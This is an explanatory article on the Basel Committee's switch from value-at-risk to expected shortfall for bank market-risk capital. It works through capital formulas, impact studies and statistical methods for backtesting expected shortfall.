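The earlier example of a bank selling protection gives an idea of why. The bank sells ten contracts, each with a premium of 1 and a payout of 100, against an event that it thinks has a 0.99% chance. Its 99% VaR is −10, a gain. If the true chance is 1.01%, the VaR is 990. The same small error moves the 99% ES only from 980 to 990. A bank trying to keep its VaR low has reason to pick positions like this one, where a slight error in the estimated chance changes VaR the most.

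*Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011), a reply to Cont and colleagues, argues that robust risk measures always generate pathological positions, known as "Good Deals". VaR is therefore steadier when the portfolio is fixed, while ES tends to be steadier once banks adapt to the rule. Since capital requirements give banks a reason to adapt, steadiness after they adapt seems more important here.

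Emmer and colleagues also compare ES with expectiles. An expectile is the level at which the average excess of losses above it, multiplied by a weight τ, equals the average shortfall of losses below it, multiplied by 1 − τ:

τ × E[max(L − ℓ, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(ℓ − L, 0)]

Here L is the loss and ℓ is the expectile. When τ is one half, the expectile is the ordinary mean, and a higher τ moves it towards the large losses. Expectiles with τ of at least one half are both coherent and elicitable, and Emmer and colleagues cite a proof by Ziegel that no other risk measure based only on the loss distribution is both.

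Expectiles have a weakness of their own. If two positions always rise and fall together, holding both gives no diversification, so the combined risk should equal the sum of the two separate risks. ES and VaR meet this condition, but an expectile can be lower than the sum, which could hide a concentration of risk. Expectiles are also harder to explain to the people who have to use them.

Emmer and colleagues, who include Tasche, an early advocate of ES, conclude that ES "seems the best for use in practice", with caveats about estimating and checking it. They concede that checking ES takes more data than checking VaR, and that VaR's lack of subadditivity may not be serious in many practical applications. But they regard VaR's failure to measure losses in the far tail as the worse defect.

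### What banks told the Committee

Banks did not collectively oppose ES when the Committee consulted them in 2012. According to Hull and White, many had used it internally for years, even though regulators required VaR.

The large French bank BNP Paribas (2012) "broadly" supported the change because ES covers the whole tail and is coherent. But it wanted the tail to start at 95% and warned that ES at higher levels would be "extremely unstable". A 95% threshold raises the number of observations in the average from about six to about twelve in a year of data. It also produces a lower ES, by about 12% if losses follow the bell curve, so the bank stood to benefit from the threshold it proposed.

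BNP Paribas objected more strongly to the rest of the package. It opposed both mandatory use of prescribed correlations between different kinds of risk and minimum requirements based on the standardised approach. It said banks would have to pay for regulatory models that were no use in day-to-day management, and they would have less reason to improve their own. It also warned that if every bank has to use the same method and that method understates losses, every bank will be short of capital at once. This danger exists whichever risk measure the regulator picks.

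In a joint response, the derivatives industry's trade association and three other financial bodies also supported the review's aims (ISDA, 2012). The response included an appendix on the VaR equivalents of ES under the generalised Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians often fit to extreme losses. Rowe thought that converting one measure into the other with a fitted curve made the change from VaR to ES less meaningful.

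### Where the two sides part

The journalist Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, summed up the consensus on ES as "more conservative, but harder to check". Both halves of that are open to dispute, and so are two further points:

- How much did protection change? If Rowe is right, ES mostly follows VaR, and any large increase in capital must come from other parts of the package.
- Can anyone check the number? Kou and Peng think the lack of a scoring rule counts heavily against ES. Emmer and colleagues think supervisors have workable tests, if they have enough data.
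- Can banks game it? ES removes the reward for placing losses just beyond a threshold, but banks still supply the estimates of how likely and how large those losses are.
- Will the rule last? The Committee cannot compel any country to adopt its standards, and a complicated package gives banks many separate things to oppose.

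## Did the new measure change how much protection banks hold?

When the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk (VaR) with expected shortfall (ES), it also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%, which offset most of the effect on capital. In its 2013 paper, the Committee said the new level would provide a "broadly similar level of risk capture" to the old one, and in its 2019 explanatory note it called the two measures "roughly equivalent". Banks' requirements changed under the new framework, sometimes greatly, but mostly because of other parts of the formula.

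### Matching 97.5% to 99%

The match comes from the bell curve, as Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, note. For losses that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one, ES has a simple form:

ES(c) = φ(z) / (1 − c)

Here z is the VaR at confidence level c, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. At 97.5%, z is 1.96 and φ(z) is 0.0584, so ES is 0.0584 / 0.025, or 2.34 standard deviations. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, about half a percent less.

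Market losses have fatter tails than this. Statisticians often describe them with Student t curves, which look like the bell curve but produce more extreme outcomes. A number called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how fat the tails are, and a lower number means fatter tails. For these curves:

ES(c) = f(t) / (1 − c) × (ν + t²) / (ν − 1)

Here t is again the VaR at level c, and f(t) is the height of the curve at t. With four degrees of freedom, the 97.5% VaR is 2.776 and the height is 0.0256. The 97.5% ES is therefore 1.023 × 3.903, or 3.99, while the 99% VaR is 3.75.

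The table repeats the calculation for three curves and adds what ES would have been if the level had stayed at 99%. Percentages show the increase over the 99% VaR.

| Curve | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.33 | 2.34 (+0.5%) | 2.67 (+15%) |
| Student t, four degrees of freedom | 3.75 | 3.99 (+7%) | 5.22 (+39%) |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 (+11%) | 7.00 (+54%) |

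Hull and White wrote that 97.5% ES is liable to be "quite a bit greater" than 99% VaR when losses do not follow the bell curve. For Student's t distributions, the difference is modest. Even with two degrees of freedom, when the tails are so fat that the variance is infinite, ES is only 27% higher. Switching to ES but keeping the 99% level would have raised the measure much more.

The Basel Committee also said the lower confidence level would give more stable results that would often be less sensitive to extreme observations. This is true compared with a 99% ES, which averages only the two or three worst losses in a year of data instead of about six. The claim is harder to defend compared with VaR, which Cont and colleagues had shown to be less sensitive than ES to a single extreme loss.

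These figures largely support Rowe's criticism that ES is a fairly stable multiple of VaR. Across three quite different curves, the multiple stays between 1.00 and 1.11. His argument fails for trading books like the earlier one, which had a VaR of 10 and an ES of 86, and ES should matter most for such books.

However, the final rules exclude some of the most likely examples from the ES calculation. The Basel Committee's 2019 standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, retains the fixed formula for securitised products and the separate VaR model for default losses, but options that pay out only in a crash remain in the ES model.

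The simulation method narrows the gap further. Banks must calculate losses directly over ten days, and they may use overlapping periods. A one-day crash then falls within ten of the 250 or so periods in a year of data, or 4% of them. Unless prices recover within the ten days, a 99% VaR calculated the same way would also reflect the crash. Neither measure will reflect a crash if the year of data doesn't contain one.

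### From expected shortfall to a capital requirement

To see how the rest of the formula works, suppose a bank owns shares in large companies and investment-grade corporate bonds, and has hedged the bonds against changes in interest rates. On recent data, the ten-day ES is 6 for the shares and 8 for the bonds. The two move independently and follow the bell curve, so their combined ES is √(6² + 8²) = 10. Their combined 99% VaR is also about 10.

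**Selling periods.** The standard assigns each source of risk a period long enough for a bank to sell or hedge the position in a crisis. Shares in large companies and major exchange rates get ten trading days, shares in small companies 20, investment-grade corporate bonds 40 and high-yield corporate bonds 60. The least liquid credit risks get 120 days. The longest period in the 2013 draft was 250 days.

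The bank starts with the ten-day ES of the whole portfolio. It then recalculates the ten-day ES with only the risks that take at least 20 days to sell, then only those that take at least 40, and so on. It scales each result by the square root of the extra time and combines them:

ES = √( ES₁² + Σ [ESⱼ × √((Hⱼ − Hⱼ₋₁) / 10)]² ), with j running from 2 to 5

Here ES₁ covers all risks, ESⱼ covers those with a selling period of at least Hⱼ, and the periods H₁ to H₅ are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days. In the example, only the bonds take longer than ten days to sell, and they appear in the 20-day and 40-day steps. The result is √(10² + 8² × 1 + 8² × 2) = 17.1. The bonds' own ES doubles from 8 to 16, because 40 days is four times ten and the square root of four is two.

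**Stress.** The bank must estimate what its current portfolio would lose in the worst twelve months on record, searching back to at least 2007. Many of the prices that affect a modern portfolio did not exist then or left no usable data. The bank therefore picks a reduced set of risk factors with a long history, which must account for at least 75% of the full ES on average. A risk factor is a market price or rate that affects the value of a position. The bank then calculates:

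ES = ES(reduced factors, stress) × ES(all factors, now) / ES(reduced factors, now)

The fraction corrects for the risk factors that the reduced set leaves out, and the standard requires it to be at least one. In the example, suppose the reduced set gives an ES of 13.7 on recent data, which is 80% of the full set's 17.1, and an ES of 34.2 in the stressed year. The stressed ES is then 34.2 × 17.1 / 13.7, or 42.7.

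This method assumes that the omitted risks make up the same share of the total in a crisis as they do now. If they grow faster than the others, as the risk in mortgage securities did in 2007, the result will be too low.

Because the benefits of diversification can vanish in a crisis, the standard counts only half the diversification benefit that banks' models calculate. The bank averages the ES for its whole portfolio with the sum of separate ES figures for each broad class of risk (interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit). If stress multiplies both parts of the example by 2.5, the shares have an ES of 15 and the bonds 40, which add up to 55. The whole-portfolio ES is 42.7, so the average is 48.9.

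**Non-modellable risk factors.** If a risk factor has too few observed prices to pass a data test, the bank must leave it out of the ES model and estimate a stressed loss for it separately. If the supervisor rejects the bank's estimate, the bank must use the largest possible loss. For most of these factors, the standard combines the losses Sₖ as follows:

N = √( (0.6 × ΣSₖ)² + 0.64 × ΣSₖ² )

The formula partly allows for diversification. If the example bank has two such factors, each with a stressed loss of 10, N is √(144 + 128) = 16.5. The 2016 rules would have given 20, the simple sum, because they allowed for diversification only for certain credit risks. The difference grows with the number of factors. A hundred factors with a loss of 1 each come to 100 under simple addition and 60.5 under the new formula.

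**The multiplier.** With M for the modelled part, after the limit on diversification, the requirement is:

capital = max(M yesterday + N yesterday, m × average M + average N)

The averages cover 60 days. The multiplier m applies to the modelled part but not to N. It is 1.5 and can rise to 2 if the bank's model performs badly in backtesting, though supervisors may set it higher for other weaknesses. Under the 1996 rule and Basel 2.5, the multiplier was three. If its figures stay steady, the example bank needs 1.5 × 48.9 + 16.5, or about 90, plus a separate amount for default risk.

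Under Basel 2.5, the same bank would have needed 3 × (10 + 25) = 105, again leaving default risk aside and assuming that its old model ignored the two non-modellable factors. The table shows the steps from one figure to the other, one change at a time.

| Change | Requirement after the change |
|---|---|
| Basel 2.5 | 105 |
| Remove the VaR based on recent data | 75 |
| Replace 99% VaR with 97.5% ES | 75 |
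| Add selling periods | 128 |
| Limit credit for diversification | 147 |
| Cut the multiplier from 3 to 1.5 | 73 |
| Add the non-modellable factors | 90 |

The size of each step depends on the order, but the change of measure has the smallest effect in any order. If losses were as fat-tailed as a Student t curve with four degrees of freedom, the change would raise the figure from 75 to 80. Selling periods add 53 in this table, and the lower multiplier subtracts 73.

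The result also depends heavily on what the bank owns. The next table replaces the bonds with other holdings that have the same ten-day risk and keeps everything else unchanged. Basel 2.5 would have required 105 in every case.

| Holding alongside the shares | Selling period | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Major currencies | 10 days | 61 |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | 40 days | 90 |
| High-yield corporate bonds | 60 days | 103 |
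| The least liquid credit risks | 120 days | 133 |

A bank's requirement can therefore fall by about two-fifths if its holdings are liquid, or rise by a quarter if they are illiquid. For the bonds, part of the higher figure replaces Basel 2.5's separate charge for downgrades, a risk the ES model can now cover because it uses longer selling periods.

### What the impact studies found

The Basel Committee tested its proposals on banks' data several times. For its *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014), 41 banks from 13 countries applied the draft rules to up to 35 invented portfolios. All worked from the same list of holdings, so differences in what the banks owned could not affect the results.

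For the largest diversified portfolio, the new ES was on average 62% higher than the sum of VaR and stressed VaR, assuming the same multiplier for both. This ES already included the draft selling periods and the limit on diversification, so the 62% does not measure the effect of changing from a quantile to an average. The final multiplier for ES was also lower, at 1.5, which turns the 62% increase into a 19% decrease.

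The exercise also found that allowing full credit for diversification, instead of none, reduced the median ES for that portfolio by 35%. If the effect is proportional, limiting the credit to half leaves ES about a quarter higher than full credit would. By comparison, the change of measure added 7% to 11% on the fat-tailed curves above.

Later studies used banks' real portfolios. Their headline results, for all market risk requirements compared with Basel 2.5, were:

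| Published | Rules tested | Date of data | Median change | Weighted average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Draft | End of 2014 | +18% | +74% |
| January 2016 | First final version | June 2015 | +22% | +40% |
| January 2019 | Revised version | End of 2017 | +16% | +22% |

The weighted average counts large requirements more heavily than small ones, and a single bank could change it substantially. Of the 78 banks in the Basel Committee's 2015 study, 44 supplied usable data. Leaving out the bank with the largest increase cut the average from 74% to 39%. A third of the banks reported that their requirements would fall.

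That study also broke down the change for banks using internal models. At the median bank, the charge based on ES fell by 43%, while the charge for default risk rose by 64% and the charge for non-modellable factors rose by 39%. Total capital under internal models rose by 13%. These are separate medians, so the components do not sum to the total, and the study applied no multiplier to ES. Even so, the increase seems to have come from the charges outside the ES model.

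The same study separately compared the old and new modelled charges at 36 banks, and the result depended heavily on the multiplier. The comparison covered everything except default risk, before any limit on diversification between classes of risk. The new charge was 26% higher at the median bank when both charges used the old multiplier of three, but 58% lower when the new charge had no multiplier. The same data imply that it would be 37% lower at the multiplier of 1.5 that the Committee eventually chose.

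The Basel Committee wrote that the choice of multiplier would have to account for the higher charge for default risk, the size of the non-modellable factors and the limit on diversification. So the multiplier let it adjust the total after everything else was set. The Committee was more open about this than it had been about the multiplier of three in 1996, but still did not explain why the total should be at one level rather than another.

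Three financial industry associations estimated the charge for non-modellable factors by combining figures that 28 large banks had submitted to the Committee, based on data from June 2015 (ISDA, GFMA and IIF, 2015). The charge made up 29% of the total proposed requirement and was 1.5 times as large as ES. If both figures use the same base, ES made up about 19% of the total. The associations were campaigning for a lower charge, and the rules were not yet final, but the Committee later agreed that this part of the framework was too severe.

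### Why the Committee reopened the 2016 rules

The Basel Committee kept collecting data after it adopted the rules in January 2016. Its *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) reported that the effect of the standardised approach was "not consistent with its initial expectations". The Committee proposed bringing requirements closer to the "originally intended level" by cutting the risk weights (the percentages this approach applies to each position) by 20–40% for interest rates and 25–50% for shares and currencies.

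In 2019 the Committee settled on cuts of 30% for interest rates and 50% for currencies. The charge for non-modellable factors had turned out "significantly greater than had originally been estimated". Some risk factors that seemed suitable for modelling had failed the data test, and adding up the stressed losses without credit for diversification had made the charge too high. The Committee relaxed the test and introduced the formula described above, and it expected these changes to reduce the charge by 60%.

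In the explanatory note, the Basel Committee directly compares three versions of the rules by applying them to the same 37 banks. The note reports market risk as a share of risk-weighted assets, the total that regulators use to set a bank's minimum capital.

| Rules | Market risk as a share of risk-weighted assets | Implied change in market risk requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Basel 2.5 | 4.4% | |
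| 2016 version | 7.2% | +69% |
| 2019 version | 5.3% | +22% |

The last column is calculated from the shares, assuming the banks' other risk-weighted assets stay the same. The 2016 version would have raised requirements by far more than the 40% the Basel Committee (2016) estimated when it adopted the rules, though that estimate used a different date and sample. The 2019 revision removed about two-thirds of the increase. Both versions used 97.5% ES, so the choice of measure cannot explain any of the difference between them.

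Market risk is a small part of most banks' capital requirements, so a 22% increase in the market risk requirement raises the minimum capital for the whole bank by only about 1%.

The 2019 estimates rest on limited data and uncertain assumptions. Most banks had not yet built the systems to calculate the new requirements, and the Basel Committee warned that its data were limited. For the non-modellable factors, the Committee replaced each bank's figure with the sample median, then cut that by 60%, the reduction it expected. It also assumed that every trading desk allowed to use a model would keep that permission, although the new tests could force some onto the standardised approach. The estimate for banks with internal models therefore depends partly on the Committee's forecast of how well its changes would work.

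### The effect of expected shortfall itself

None of these studies ran the obvious control of applying the whole new framework twice, once with 97.5% ES and once with 99% VaR, so the effect of the measure has to be inferred from other evidence.

The curves suggest an increase of between 0.5% and 11% in the modelled part of the requirement, and more for positions with rare, very large losses. The 2019 estimates also suggest a small effect. The median requirement rose by 40% among banks that used only the standardised approach and by 5% among banks with internal models. Only the second group calculates ES from its own models, so the larger median increase was at banks that had not switched from modelled VaR to modelled ES. The weighted averages were closer, at 30% and 20%.

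Expected shortfall influenced the standardised approach indirectly, because the Basel Committee used it in setting the risk weights. But the Committee then cut some of those weights by up to half to reach the total it wanted.

Regulators could have raised capital requirements by keeping VaR and increasing the multiplier. They adopted expected shortfall to make the requirement grow with the size of rare losses, and the averages in the impact studies cannot show whether it does. In the 2019 study, a quarter of banks faced a decrease of at least 19% and another quarter an increase of at least 58%, so the framework shifted capital between banks as well as adding to the total. But the worked example produces a spread nearly as wide from differences in selling periods alone, with no rare losses, so these results are not evidence that expected shortfall directed capital towards the banks with the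 most tail risk.

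## Can a limit on average tail losses be checked against experience?

Supervisors backtest a bank's risk model by comparing its past forecasts with the losses that followed. Value-at-risk (VaR) is easy to backtest because each day's loss either exceeds the forecast or doesn't. A day's loss gives no such yes-or-no result for expected shortfall (ES), and after 2011 some experts doubted that anyone could backtest it at all. Statisticians now have several workable methods, but most need far more than a year of data to detect a moderate error. The Basel Committee still tests banks' models by counting the days when losses exceed VaR.

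### Counting exceptions

The count of exceptions, days when a bank's loss exceeds its VaR, dates from the 1996 rule. In the current version, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its results on each of the last 250 trading days. The number of exceptions determines the bank's zone, which is green, amber (yellow in older texts) or red, and its capital multiplier.

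The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance of each outcome for models of different quality, assuming that exceptions are independent. The last three columns below show how often a model would land in each zone if losses exceeded its VaR on 1% of days, as they would for an accurate model, or on 2% or 3% of days.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | 1% of days | 2% of days | 3% of days |
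|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions a year, but it has about an 11% chance of producing five or more, which would take it out of the green zone. Over ten independent years, it has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. A model that produces exceptions at twice the expected rate has a 44% chance of staying green in any given year. Moving the boundary would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single cut-off and created the amber zone, where supervisors should invite the bank to explain its results before they act.

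The count also doesn't reflect timing. Sixteen exceptions in one quarter, as UBS had in 2007, are more alarming than sixteen spread over several years, because they suggest that the model has stopped working.

Even so, a supervisor can test a bank's VaR forecasts by counting exceptions, without knowing the shape of the tail or how the bank's model works. If the one-day forecasts are correct, the number of exceptions follows a known distribution, and Nolde and Ziegel call it remarkable that this requires essentially no assumptions about the losses.

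### Why expected shortfall has no such count

An exception count doesn't measure the size of losses. The earlier trading book loses 200 on 1% of days. If a bank expected that loss to be only 50, it would calculate its 97.5% ES as 26 instead of 86. But its 99% VaR would still be correct, so it would pass the test as often as a bank with a perfect model.

A supervisor can't check an ES forecast just by counting the days on which losses exceed it, because the expected count depends on the shape of the tail, which the supervisor doesn't know. If losses follow a normal distribution, they exceed the true 97.5% ES on 0.97% of days. If they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, they do so on 0.75% of days.

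Losses should exceed the 97.5% ES on no more than 2.5% of days, so a supervisor could at least use that as a ceiling. But *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) points out that this check misses losses that have become larger without becoming more frequent. In the example, losses exceed the bank's forecast of 26 on only 1% of days, well below the 2.5% ceiling.

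Wang and Yu also cite a more general result from 2026. A test statistic of the kind they study that uses only a day's loss and the ES forecast for that day cannot be valid for every loss distribution and still respond to every understatement of ES. A usable test needs more, such as a VaR forecast or assumptions about how losses behave.

### What elicitability proves

The doubts about backtesting ES came largely from a 2011 paper by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. He showed that ES is not elicitable, so it lacks the kind of scoring rule that Kou and Peng consider important.

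For example, suppose one portfolio loses exactly 10 every day, and another loses 20 on 1.25% of days and nothing on the rest. Both have a 97.5% expected shortfall of 10. If a trader tosses a coin each morning to decide which portfolio to hold, the worst 2.5% of days consists of 0.625% of all days with a loss of 20 and 1.875% with a loss of 10, so the expected shortfall is 12.5.

If a suitable scoring rule existed, a forecast of 10 would get the best average score for each portfolio. The average score under the coin toss is halfway between the scores for the two portfolios, so 10 would also be the best forecast for the coin toss. But the correct forecast is 12.5, so no such rule can exist. VaR doesn't have this problem, because mixing two portfolios with the same VaR gives the same VaR.

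This means that nobody can reliably rank competing ES forecasts by a score that uses only those forecasts and the losses. Variance is not elicitable either, yet statisticians routinely test variance forecasts. Gneiting therefore drew too strong a conclusion when, according to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016), he suggested that ES's lack of elicitability called into question both its backtesting and its use in risk management.

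### Testing a model without ranking it

Acerbi and Székely made the main reply in 2014. They pointed out that a scoring rule is needed to decide which of two models is better, but not to check whether one model's forecasts fit the losses. Gneiting accepted this distinction in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015), written with Fissler and Ziegel, which states that elicitability "is not relevant" for checking a single model.

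Acerbi and Székely proposed several tests. One of them looks only at days when the loss L exceeded VaR, and compares each loss with the ES forecast for that day:

Z = 1 − average of (L / ES) over the exception days

*Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) applies this test to a new type of model and explains that Z should average zero if the forecasts are right and fall below zero if they understate the risk. In the trading book above, the 97.5% VaR is zero, so every loss is an exception. The average loss on those days is 86 and the forecast is 26, so Z is about −2.3, far enough below zero to reveal an error that the exception count missed.

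Another version divides the sum of those ratios by the expected number of exceptions, so it also responds when exceptions are too frequent. McNeil and Frey published a similar test in 2000, based on the difference between each loss and the ES forecast, so methods for backtesting ES existed well before the argument about elicitability.

Such tests need more information than an exception count does. To decide how far below zero is too far, the tester has to simulate losses from the bank's own forecast distribution, so the bank must record the whole tail it predicted each day. The tests also need days with large losses. If the loss of 200 occurred on one day in a thousand, 78% of trading years would have no such loss.

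### Scoring the two measures together

Fissler and Ziegel then found that VaR and ES can be scored as a pair, even though ES cannot be scored alone. One simple version of their score, for a VaR forecast v and a positive ES forecast e, is:

score = [v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − c)] / e + ln e − 1

Lower scores are better. If v is the true VaR, the expression in square brackets averages the true ES. Any worse choice of v raises that average, so the bank needs an accurate VaR to score well. When v is the true VaR, the average score is lowest if e equals the true ES. In the example, the bank's forecast of 26 would score 5.57 on average, while the correct forecast of 86 would score 4.45.

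### Testing several thresholds at once

Emmer and colleagues suggested staying closer to the existing count. They approximate ES by averaging VaR at four confidence levels:

ES(97.5%) ≈ ¼ × [VaR(97.5%) + VaR(98.125%) + VaR(98.75%) + VaR(99.375%)]

If all four VaR forecasts hold up, the ES forecast is probably sound too. For a bell curve, approximating ES from the four VaR forecasts gives 2.19 standard deviations instead of 2.34, because the approximation leaves out the end of the tail.

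Kratz and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test. For each day, they count how many thresholds the loss exceeded, then check whether the totals match what the model predicts. They tried the test on simulated losses from Student t distributions, with a forecaster who knew the average and standard deviation but assumed a normal distribution. The forecaster's 97.5% ES was about 14% too low when the true distribution had five degrees of freedom, and 20% too low when it had three.

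The table shows how often two of their tests detected the mistake. One counts exceptions at 99%, and the other uses eight thresholds starting at 97.5%. Both rejected a correct model roughly 4% to 7% of the time.

| Trading days | Five degrees: 99% count | Five degrees: eight thresholds | Three degrees: 99% count | Three degrees: eight thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 18% | 22% | 14% | 35% |
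| 500 | 34% | 37% | 25% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 62% | 31% | 88% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 90% | 49% | 99% |

With one year of data, the better test misses the milder error nearly 80% of the time. The Committee's cut-off of five exceptions catches that error 32% of the time, but only because it also rejects more correct models. Using several thresholds has a large advantage after about four years, but by then a bank may have replaced its positions and its model.

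Even with eight thresholds, the test doesn't fully account for the size of losses. The highest threshold is at about 99.7%, and the test treats losses of 200 and 2,000 alike if both exceed it.

### Comparing a bank's model with a standard one

Fissler and colleagues, and Nolde and Ziegel, recommend using the joint score to compare the bank's model with a standard model chosen by the regulator. They point out that a bank that fails an ordinary backtest has to use the regulator's standardised approach, which nobody has put through the same test and which may be worse than the model it replaces.

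Passing an ordinary backtest shows only that the data did not contradict the model, and a short record can rule out few models. A regulator could instead reverse the burden of proof and approve a bank's model only if it scored significantly better than the standard one. Fissler and colleagues compare this to drug approval, where the manufacturer has to show that a treatment works. Their scheme gives a model green if it is significantly better, red if it is significantly worse, and yellow if it is neither.

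In 10,000 simulations of 250-day records, ordinary and comparative tests gave similar results when the bank's model used daily information that the standard model ignored. Each put the bank in the green zone between 87% and 94% of the time. The results differed when the bank had the cruder model and the standard model used the daily information. The bank still tended to pass ordinary backtests, because they assess forecasts only against the information used to make them. A bank can therefore pass even if it ignores information that would have improved its forecasts.

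Comparative tests have practical problems. Many scores are valid for VaR and ES, and the choice of score can affect which model wins. Nolde and Ziegel report that in one set of real-data examples, almost no forecast beat another on every valid score. Regulators would also need a standard model to compare with, and the Basel standardised approach can't fill that role because it produces a capital requirement rather than daily forecasts of VaR and ES.

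### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the latest research concerns tests that a supervisor can run continuously. An ordinary test is designed for a fixed period, so if a supervisor repeats it every day and acts on the first failure, even a good model will probably fail eventually.

A method called e-backtesting, by Wang, Wang and Ziegel, avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the bank's forecasts. The supervisor starts with an imaginary 1 and each day bets a share λ of the total. The bet pays:

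e = max(L − VaR, 0) / [(1 − c) × (ES − VaR)]

The day's result multiplies the total by 1 − λ + λe. If the bank's VaR is correct and its ES is high enough, e averages at most one, so the supervisor cannot expect to make money. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the supervisor keeps betting. A total of 20 is therefore good evidence that the bank has understated its ES.

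In the earlier example, with an ES forecast of 26 instead of 86, a loss of 200 pays about 308 times the bet. A supervisor who bet 0.9% every day, close to the best possible share, would typically need about 480 trading days, or almost two years, to reach 20 and detect that the forecast was less than a third of the true ES.

*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) measures how long detection takes more generally. The table gives the days needed for an 80% chance of reaching 20 when losses follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The second column gives the resulting error in ES, calculated from the distribution's formula.

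| Error in the forecasts | ES too low by | Days at 95% | Days at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR and ES both half their true size | 50% | 90 | 176 |
| VaR and ES both 20% too low | 20% | 842 | 2,343 |
| VaR correct, gap between VaR and ES 80% too small | 24% at 95%, 20% at 99% | 433 | 2,169 |
| VaR correct, gap between VaR and ES half its true size | 15% at 95%, 12% at 99% | 1,525 | more than 6,000 |

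Six thousand trading days is about 24 years. When VaR is correct, the number of days needed to find an error grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − c), where c is the confidence level, so the 97.5% level should need about twice as many days as the 95% level. The last error in the table would then take around 12 years to find.

Supervisors can thus expect to catch a bank that halves its risk figures, but an understatement of 10% or 20% could go undetected for years. Oestmann and Dickhaus also tested forecasts that were about right on average but never changed, and so were too low in turbulent periods. These errors are even harder to detect. With skewed, fat-tailed losses, 6,000 days were often not enough.

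The original e-backtest requires a correct VaR forecast, which a supervisor may not have. Wang and Yu propose versions that use only losses and ES forecasts. Their version for changing markets raises an alarm only if the evidence is strong enough under every VaR path that a standard volatility model allows, so it relies on an assumption about how volatility behaves instead of a VaR forecast. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) deals with forecasts that machine learning produces from large data sets, where errors in estimating the model can distort an ordinary backtest.

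### What the Committee tests

The Basel Committee adopted none of these methods as its required test. ES sets the capital requirement, and the traffic-light count of VaR exceptions determines whether the multiplier rises. Banks may also run other tests.

Supervisors test a one-day VaR, but capital depends on an ES calculated for a year of severe stress and extended for long selling periods. The Basel Committee explains that comparing longer forecasts with actual results would mean little, because a large bank's positions change a lot within a few days. The stressed ES also estimates losses in a crisis, so results from ordinary years cannot show whether it is right.

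Banks keep two counts of exceptions, one based on the day's actual result and the other on the hypothetical result if the bank had kept the previous evening's positions all day, without new trades or fees. The higher count applies. A day with a missing result or forecast also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by losing data.

Each trading desk must use the standardised approach if, within 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are loose, since an accurate model would have about 2.5 and 6 exceptions respectively. The Basel Committee's probabilities imply that a desk whose losses exceeded its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times as often as they should, would still stay within the limit of 12 more than half the time.

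This leniency is partly justified. A bank with 50 desks and perfect models would expect about five desks to have five or more exceptions each year, so applying the bank-wide boundary to desks would regularly penalize them for good models. But the desk limits can reliably catch only very poor models, and they too count exceptions without measuring their size. The bank that expected a loss of 50 instead of 200 has correct VaR forecasts at both levels, and would pass as easily as a bank with a perfect model.

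### Checking the model's parts

Two other tests examine what goes into the ES calculation. The profit-and-loss attribution test checks the risk model's simplified pricing. A desk's traders usually value their positions with a detailed pricing model, while the risk model uses a simpler version so that it can run many scenarios. The test compares the profit or loss that the two models give for the same positions under each day's actual market movements.

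The Basel Committee requires two comparisons of the models' daily results over 250 days. One is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the days in the same order from worst to best. The other is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any given result, each model has some share of days that fall below it, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two models' shares. If one model shows a loss of more than 1 million on 20% of days and the other on 10%, the statistic is at least 0.10.

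| Zone | Rank correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | below 0.09 | The desk may use its model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | The desk keeps its model but pays a surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

The profit and loss attribution test can expose a model that leaves out an important source of risk, if that source moved during the year. It doesn't check whether the bank has the right probabilities for future movements, and its result depends mostly on ordinary days. Suppose a risk model matched the pricing model perfectly on 244 of 250 days but showed the six worst losses as the six largest gains. The rank correlation would still be 0.86 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic only 0.024, so the desk would be in the green zone. Those six days are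 roughly the worst 2.5% of the year, the part ES is supposed to measure.

The price-count test separates the risk factors that a bank may include in its ES model from the non-modellable ones. Under the companion chapter on model requirements, also part of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a risk factor passes if the bank can find either:

- at least 24 real prices in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four;
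- at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months.

Only one price per day counts, and it must come from a trade or a committed quote (one at which the dealer must trade).

Changes that help a bank pass one of the two tests can make the other harder to pass. If a bank divides a set of interest rates into many narrow maturity bands, its risk model matches the pricing model more closely, but each band is less likely to have enough prices. The Basel Committee acknowledges this trade-off and tells banks to consider it when they design their models. Regulators later relaxed parts of this testing regime.

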